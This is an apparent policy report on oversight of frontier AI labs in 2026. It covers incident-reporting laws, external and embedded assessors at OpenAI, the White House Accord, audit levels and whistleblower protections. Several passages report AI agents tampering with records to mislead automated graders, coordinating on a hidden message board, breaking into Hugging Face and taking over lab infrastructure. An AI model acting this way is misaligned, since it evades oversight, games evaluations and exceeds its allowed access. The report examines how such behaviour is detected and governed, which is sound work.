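California defines an incident narrowly, and that definition matters more than its deadline. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the law defines as a risk of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

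The Medicare breach fits none of these categories easily. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face incident fits the last one. OpenAI found its models had sometimes tried to tamper with records of their work to mislead the automated graders, but it saw little sign that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. So OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report either incident. It mentions no filing with California or the AI Office in its technical report.

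The European code, which OpenAI has signed, covers cyberattacks more clearly. Its five-day deadline starts when a company learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI learned this on 20 July and had made the incident public by the next day. But the code mainly covers models on the European market, and it is unclear how far it applies to an internal research model that the company never meant to sell. The European Commission also had no power to fine developers until August 2026.

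A deadline would have made more difference in the Medicare case. Under a five-day rule in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, and under a 15-day rule by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. Neither rule would have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadlines all run from when the company learns of the incident. A lab that misses an incident because it does not search its records breaks no deadline. The laws also do not specify how senior an employee must be for their knowledge to count as the company's. An engineer who sees an agent on the internet in late May may not recognise it as an incident, and by the time a security chief does, the attack may be over.

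Congress may change these rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a federal law that would require developers to report critical incidents, publish safety cases and undergo audits, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Earlier versions would have overridden state AI laws, so the law could either add to labs' duties in California and New York or replace them, depending on its details.

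### How pilots report mistakes

Aviation has an older system for learning from incidents that did no serious harm. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard about the incident.

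The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards and put the reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. Airlines must report accidents separately, so the programme's confidentiality does not conceal them.

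SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but unlike the aviation system, it has no way to warn others promptly about minor incidents, which would have helped TWA. California's summaries will appear once a year and cover only incidents that meet the law's high threshold. Six weeks passed between the first sighting of OpenAI's message board and the break-in at Hugging Face, about as long as between the two flights. A yearly summary would have come too late to warn any other lab running similar tests, and the sighting was too minor to appear in it.

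Anonymity is harder to arrange for AI labs than for flight crews, because thousands of crews fly similar approaches and there are only a handful of labs. If a lab reported that its agents had broken into a model-hosting site, anyone in the industry could guess which lab it was. But an early warning can leave out most of the details. In late May 2026, it would have been enough to tell other labs that agents in separate tests had started leaving each other messages, and that some agents had reached the internet.

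## What can outside assessors see inside a lab, and what may they say?

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI, but outsiders checked part of the story. In late July 2026 the company let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study the agents' records at its offices. Like the cleared reviewers of secret government programmes, they saw confidential material and could publish only some of what they learned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings and the terms they worked under.

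### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers originally had two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back twice because of gaps they had pointed out in their private reports. On 5 and 6 August it explained how it had put the data together and let them run more experiments. On 15 and 16 August it gave them a more complete set of transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

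On the last visit, the researchers corrected at least one misunderstanding. The name "PHASEONE" kept appearing on the board, and they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. If the researchers had stopped after two days, they might have described a coordinator as a stage of a plan.

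They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the test's automated scorer worked than in stealing the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also tampered with the evidence, though only on a small scale, by making it look as though they had run a different command. A reviewer who relied on the transcripts alone, without checking for such changes, would have trusted some false records.

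The three researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their data did not include all the communications of the agents they were studying, and they never learned why so many of those agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

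### What the invitation left out

OpenAI limited the researchers' work to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. That scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and it was not their job to check its claims.

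These exclusions matter more than anything in the report to anyone who wants to know how well OpenAI makes decisions. The three outsiders did not examine why on-call staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June, or who approved the restart in July. The first sighting of the message board, in late May, fell outside the dates under review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour, as on its models. Three people with six days could hardly have covered more, and OpenAI was still investigating, but it could have invited someone to examine the human decisions later.

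The researchers could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other non-public information before publication. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published report to thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report. According to a statement at the top of the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

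Besides its redactions, OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admitted knowing that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. This concern affected their judgement while drafting, editing and redacting, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

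Reviewers rarely admit this, and the admission makes their factual findings more credible. But it also means readers can infer little from the report's mild tone. The researchers had a respectable motive, since a harsh report might have prevented the next investigation at OpenAI or elsewhere. However, every reviewer who works by invitation has this motive, and it grows with the seriousness of the finding. The JASON scientists depended on their sponsors in a similar way, but they had several sponsors and friends in Congress.

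Even so, the terms were better than those METR had accepted two months earlier. On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. OpenAI let METR query the model remotely, including a version without safeguards, and read its raw reasoning. This access was generous by the standards of the time, but METR could not see what agents were doing inside the company.

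Apollo Research concludes from the incident that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This is the main argument for embedded assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that evaluators who work on the lab's premises can see more under stronger security controls, because the lab does not have to send sensitive material off-site.

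### The four pilots of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of several of these agreements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

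| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their makers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Released and unreleased models, partly trained versions, some training data and test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, alerts from monitoring |
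| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | How to monitor, debug and align training runs | The internal workings of models |

METR has more freedom than it had in August. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

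Goodfire is closer to a contractor, as Mowshowitz points out. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it as a check on the company.

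None of the four assessments covers how executives decide on a launch or how staff pass warnings upwards. A reviewer might notice problems with either while looking for something else, but nobody is assigned to find them. The GovAI paper recommends starting with three areas: how a lab monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions it applies to them, and whether its models are aligned. The pilots concentrate on monitoring and alignment and cover permissions less, although the agents in the Hugging Face case did their damage by reaching systems they should not have been able to reach.

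### Time, money and the choice of people

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its staff six weeks, starting in early December. The GovAI paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo plans two reports, which comes close to that pace while the pilot lasts.

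A short visit works well for answering a question about one test or one training run, but poorly for observing how a lab makes decisions. A launch may come two weeks after the assessors leave, and a lab that knows the dates can postpone difficult work until after the visit, even without intending to deceive anyone. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

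Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides it with computing, devices and temporary office space. METR's standard policy is similar. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assessors still depend on the lab to invite them back. Refusing payment also limits who can do the work, because a nonprofit must find other funds for several months of skilled labour.

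OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable, since a foreign intelligence service would want to recruit someone with access to unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use it to keep out a capable critic. Publishing the number of rejected candidates, with the general ground for each rejection, would make that harder to do unnoticed.

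### Whom may the assessors talk to?

Reviewers of secret work often learn most by talking to people, since documents record what their writers thought important. Emilio Segrè found the danger at Oak Ridge by asking workers what they planned to do with a container. OpenAI's pilots restrict such conversations more than they restrict access to some of the models.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss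 their work.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and request official statements about things they have learned informally. It also said that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are fair points about a pilot, since a lab cannot sensibly let visitors read every message about unreleased products, employees' medical leave or unfixed weaknesses from the first day.

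But even a list drawn up in good faith can leave out the employees who know about a problem. Suppose that 40 people work on a project, two of them have noticed a serious problem, and the company approves ten people without knowing about it. The chance that the list includes neither of the two is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%. With 20 approved people it is about 24%. Either employee could still approach the assessors, but OpenAI would then know who had done it, and employees who doubt the company's judgement are the most likely to be deterred by that.

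Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. This rule can help prevent errors, because a single employee may be mistaken or may be guessing about another team's work. But it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that could embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

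### Redaction, and the right to say what is missing

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is an improvement on the June terms, under which OpenAI's communications staff had to approve METR's text. The rule is still hard to enforce, because almost any fact that makes a lab look bad is also non-public, and a company that wanted to hide it could usually cite confidentiality instead.

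Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The pilot's terms also bar Transluce from publishing any results about models that exist only for internal use. This second restriction damages public oversight more, since it would cover models like the one that led the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that such a model deceives its testers, it could not tell the public.

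The assessors can, however, publish the conditions they worked under. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will use a standard format from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should let readers compare its conditions with those of other assessments.

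This right matters because a clean report means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the assessor looked. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious undisclosed problem. An assessor with wide access would find it 80% of the time, one with narrow access would find it 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. A clean report should lower the reader's estimate to about 8% (0.06/0.76) if the assessor had wide access, but only to about 26% (0.24/0.94) if the access was narrow. Without a description of the access, the reader cannot tell which estimate is right, and the lab would prefer that readers assume the lower one.

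A published refusal is also weak evidence that the answer is embarrassing, if the lab refuses more often when it is. But if the lab refuses all requests of a certain kind on principle, those refusals reveal nothing about the answers. And readers who know that an important paragraph is missing still don't know what was in it, so the right to publish limitations protects readers from false reassurance more than it informs them.

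Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that another of OpenAI's conditions is time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is plainly right for a flaw in a safeguard, but it makes less sense for a finding about the company's procedures, because attackers could not exploit it.

### The copy that goes to the board

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, the group of directors at the OpenAI Foundation that can delay a launch. This may be the most valuable term in any of the pilots, because the committee can read results withheld from the public, including those about internal models, without relying on executives' summaries. Senator Rockefeller, by contrast, had to judge a surveillance programme from briefings by the people who ran it.

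The committee also helps settle disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to executives and the committee. If that does not help, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

These arrangements have two weaknesses. First, the procedure covers disagreements about the conditions of the work, but an assessor who finds something alarming in the second week needs an equally clear way to report it. A full report in January would be no use to directors deciding on a launch in December. Second, the committee must be willing to act on what it reads, and no public rule requires it to answer an assessor in writing, just as nobody had to answer Israel's devil's advocate in 2023.

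### What the labs had promised

On 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November terms do not meet that description. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR, Von Arx compared it to the access of an employee who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues and has no Slack. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

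Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme at OpenAI, answered that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims. Both descriptions can be accurate. Some assessors can read the raw reasoning of an unreleased model, which an employee with no special clearance might never see. Assessors may therefore be better placed than many employees to test a model, but they are much worse placed than almost any employee to find out what worries the company's staff.

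Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable subjects when nobody was forcing it to, but that it appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He hopes he is wrong about the retreat and that the pilots will lead to something broader. Transluce's planned follow-up is some evidence that they will. The middle of 2027 would be a fair time to judge, since OpenAI will have had a chance to widen access by then.

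Altman was responding to Anthropic, which had already pledged to host independent evaluators with the access of an employee. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. NPR reports that the assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Anthropic evidently allowed outsiders to reach and publish a conclusion that its critics could use. That is better evidence of openness than a promise, but one report on one question does not establish that evaluators have an employee's access, or that they will be present when the company makes its next big decision.

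### The White House Accord

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting a different and looser commitment. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, usually called the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points. The companies will adopt controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, and give the staff responsible enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking. They will also have third parties evaluate them, and an independent committee of each company's board will review progress reports on its controls.

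The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. The August investigation suggests otherwise, since three outsiders learned a good deal in six days, though they needed OpenAI's help to do so.

The signatories at first had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they agreed on some in early December.

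| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates commit the companies to hiring an auditor, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish or for a public report. The company also picks the auditor, and Team B showed how much a review's findings depend on who chooses the reviewers. A board committee that reviews the company's own progress reports would know only what management chose to include, unless the auditor also reports to the committee directly.

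*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive move towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks. How much the accord helps labs correct errors will depend largely on their contracts with the auditors. A company could satisfy it with an embedded assessor who sends an unredacted report to the board, or with a consultant who spends an afternoon checking that the right documents exist.

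### A common scale for audits

In January 2026, AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

OpenAI's pilots would probably fall near the bottom of this scale, because they last weeks or months and OpenAI decides which models, tests and people the assessors see. Nobody yet knows how to audit a working lab at the highest level. If a company announced that it had passed an external audit, a customer, insurer or regulator could ask at which level, and could require a higher one for a more dangerous model.

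A level measures how closely the auditor looked, not how safe the company is, and the two are easy to confuse in a press release. Somebody must also check that auditors award the levels honestly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on the accord, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. An auditor whose clients can go elsewhere next year has the same reason to be gentle that METR described, and usually has a fee at stake as well.

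### Auditors on the payroll

A lab could also have its own staff check its decisions, provided they answer to someone other than the executives. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued that frontier labs need an internal audit function like those at banks and other large companies. He used a common framework with three lines. The people who build and run the models manage the risks in their own work. Specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them. Internal auditors examine whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board of directors, typically to its audit committee.

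Such auditors would avoid several of the problems in the pilots. They already have the company's clearance, so a lab could let them read internal messages and talk to anyone without giving an outsider its secrets. They stay all year and can look at decisions that nobody would think to show a visitor. At OpenAI, an internal auditor could have compared the on-call decision of 27 June with the company's incident rules, asked who knew about it, and told the safety committee before the tests restarted. This might not have happened within ten days, though, because auditors usually work on a plan agreed months ahead.

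Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that managers may capture it, and that its quality depends on its people. A board can reduce the risk of capture by appointing the head of audit directly and setting that person's pay, but it cannot remove the blind spots that people share after years in one company. Outside assessors could compensate by re-examining a sample of the internal auditors' cases each year, which would require much less access than examining everything. The internal safety teams that the accord's signatories have promised are not a substitute for internal audit unless they also report to the board.

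### Testing a model that neither side can copy

An evaluator may also have to keep its questions secret from the lab, because they contain dangerous biological knowledge or because the lab could train its model on them. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help on 20 of 200 secret questions. If the lab learned the questions and trained the model to refuse them, it might help on only two, while still helping on 9% of similar questions outside the test. The risk would appear to have fallen by nine-tenths when it had fallen by only one-tenth.

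*Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of secret models, argues that an effective evaluation must protect the privacy of both sides, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods for doing so. AVERI's double-blind evaluation uses a hardware method, a secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer whose contents stay encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read them.

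In outline, such a test has four steps:

1. The lab and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may report.
2. The hardware produces a signed proof that the enclave is running exactly that program.
3. Each side checks the proof, then sends in its own material in encrypted form: the lab its model, the evaluator its questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results, such as the number of dangerous answers.

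The evaluator tests the model without getting a copy of the weights or showing the lab the questions. A government could use the same method to test a model with classified material that it would not trust any company with.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program they agreed on. The evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the lab uses. The lab can record a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would change if the weights were altered, but someone with access to the lab's own systems must then compare it with the fingerprint of the model in service.

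The method works best for questions that both sides can define in advance. In the August investigation, the researchers needed to follow unexpected leads, ask how OpenAI had built its data, and ask again when the answers were incomplete. They could not have done that with a program that releases only agreed scores. But a lab that used enclaves for routine tests of dangerous capabilities would need to show its weights to fewer people, and could then trust assessors to read more of its records and talk to more of its staff.

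## What happens to employees who object or take concerns outside?

Outside assessors visit a lab for weeks or months, but its employees are there when a test goes wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents using an improvised message board, and two employees had already warned executives about gaps in monitoring. One reason Senator Coons's office (2025) gave for a bill to protect AI whistleblowers is that companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do.

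A closed group can lose this knowledge by keeping employees out of a decision or by making it risky for them to speak. The risk matters most when few people know of a problem. Suppose each employee who notices one has a 50% chance of raising it, and a colleague's dismissal lowers this to 20%. If five employees noticed, the chance that at least one speaks falls from 97% to 67%. If only two noticed, because the lab divides up its information, it falls from 75% to 36%.

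### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

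OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but did not give specifics or link the dismissals to METR. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

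The researchers had published a letter the day before, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". The letter and their posts on social media give a different explanation for each of them:

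- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he says.
- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT staff to remove it, which they failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
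- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning and notice dangerous intentions. He says he coordinated this with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which had raised concerns that such models would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own work on limits that several companies would share.

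These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A rule against sending confidential material outside can be clear even if nobody has written down what an invited investigator may receive. Korbak had also studied why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, a subject where the reasons are hard to separate from the secrets.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established what material the three mishandled, who received it, or whether the rule they broke was written down at the time. Nor do outsiders know whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs, or whether the Safety and Security Committee looked at the dismissals before or after it received the letter. OpenAI has some reason to keep the evidence private, since publishing it could reveal the information the company was trying to protect. But a reviewer cleared to see it could compare the dated policies with the messages,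 and OpenAI has not announced such a review.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI signed up in November. Employees' fear of speaking may persist, especially since the November terms limit which employees some assessors may talk to freely.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for alleged leaking. *The Information* reported at the time that it was not clear what they had leaked. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He had also written a memo after the forum intrusion of 2023, arguing that OpenAI's security was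 too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with some directors. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner, like Korbak and Balesni two years later, thought he was following normal practice when he shared work with outside researchers. The company could have made such disputes less likely by giving staff written rules on exactly what they may send to whom, and by naming someone to answer doubtful cases quickly. The 2026 letter asks for rules of this kind.

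OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to say anything negative about the company, or risk losing their vested equity. The agreement forbade signatories from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them, released most former employees from their promises and said it would not take back their equity. Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some of its own agreements and removed them that summer.

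Dismissals are harder to judge than contracts, because an employer rarely writes down a bad motive. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. OpenAI would also struggle to prove its innocence to employees who cannot see the file, so even a justified dismissal may discourage others from speaking up.

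### Internal channels, a petition and a resignation

Anthropic employees can anonymously report possible breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if they concern that officer's own conduct, and the company promises not to retaliate. This process is useful for reporting a broken commitment, but less useful for an employee who thinks the two people in charge followed the policy and still made a bad decision. That employee would have to rely on the internal criticism that accompanies each Risk Report.

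OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Employees can go to a manager, legal or human resources staff, or an anonymous hotline, and the policy affirms their right to contact government agencies. Neither company appears to have published how many reports it receives or an example of a report that changed a decision. The absence of examples is only weak evidence of failure, since a channel that works well would settle problems before outsiders heard of them.

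Employees who sign a petition give up confidentiality, but a large group is harder to dismiss than a small one. By the count in the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with the three who were dismissed. OpenAI's directors faced similar collective pressure in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to follow Altman out. The petition also popularised Wang's term "pacing" for managing the speed of frontier development. OpenAI used the term in the title of its August post on pausing training, and Amodei used it for his essay on Anthropic's delay. But both companies also had recent security incidents, and no public record shows that the petition changed either decision. A petition is also a poor way to report a particular fault, because most signatories will not know the facts.

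Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up his equity, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), but the Republican leaders of both chambers showed no sign of urgency. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that Coxon was to testify on 5 October before the New York City Council, which had also called representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

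Coxon therefore drew legislators' attention, though he had not obtained a new law by then. His warning concerned what his colleagues believed, so he could speak without exposing a technical secret, but this also limited what others could do with it. A legislator could check a dated test result or an ignored email, but not a prediction about the end of the decade. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

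### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which requires labs to report serious incidents, also protects some of their employees. The European Union has broader rules, and Congress is considering its own bill.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law's safety rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Not mentioned |
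| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with a link through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Covered, if revealing them is necessary to expose the breach |
| Pending US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people at the company who can act | Not mentioned |

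SB 53, as published on FindLaw, requires a large developer to give covered employees an anonymous way to report a danger, and to tell the person who reported it each month what it has done in response. The developer must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This partly solves the problem of proving the company's motive.

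The law is weaker on who may report and what counts as a danger. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that the definition of a covered employee, given on FindLaw, could include a large part of a lab's staff or only a few members of its safety team. Other employees have protection only when they report a violation of law. The law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although labs often use them for safety testing. The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk in a single incident. An engineer who saw two agents exchanging messages in May 2026 could hardly have been confident that the danger met that threshold.

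Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* explains that a lab need not report the specifics of a danger until harm has occurred, so early warnings depend on employees who may be unsure whether the law protects them. California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although an employee who sues can win damages.

Senators introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and two of its sponsors offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the whistleblower bill, a dismissed employee could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill also covers dangers to the public even when the employer has broken no law, which LawAI considers its most important feature. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring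 might have met this standard more easily than California's. They had written to their own executives, and the bill protects internal warnings too.

The federal bill doesn't protect employees who go to the press. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a charity that advises such employees, wants to add protection for public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious (AIWI). The EU directive already allows an employee to go public if the authorities have not acted within a set period, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But it's doubtful how far European rules would help someone dismissed in San Francisco.

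None of the three laws would clearly protect the conduct for which Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him. METR is a private organisation, not a government authority or a superior, so messages to it fall outside the reporting channels covered by the two American laws. Labs increasingly invite private assessors to do work that a regulator might otherwise do, but the law treats an employee who speaks to these assessors like one who speaks to any other outsider.

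Trade secrets can also make it riskier to report a concern. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent a protected report, so a lab could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who makes one. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a lawful but dangerous training method would therefore have less certain protection than one who reports a crime.

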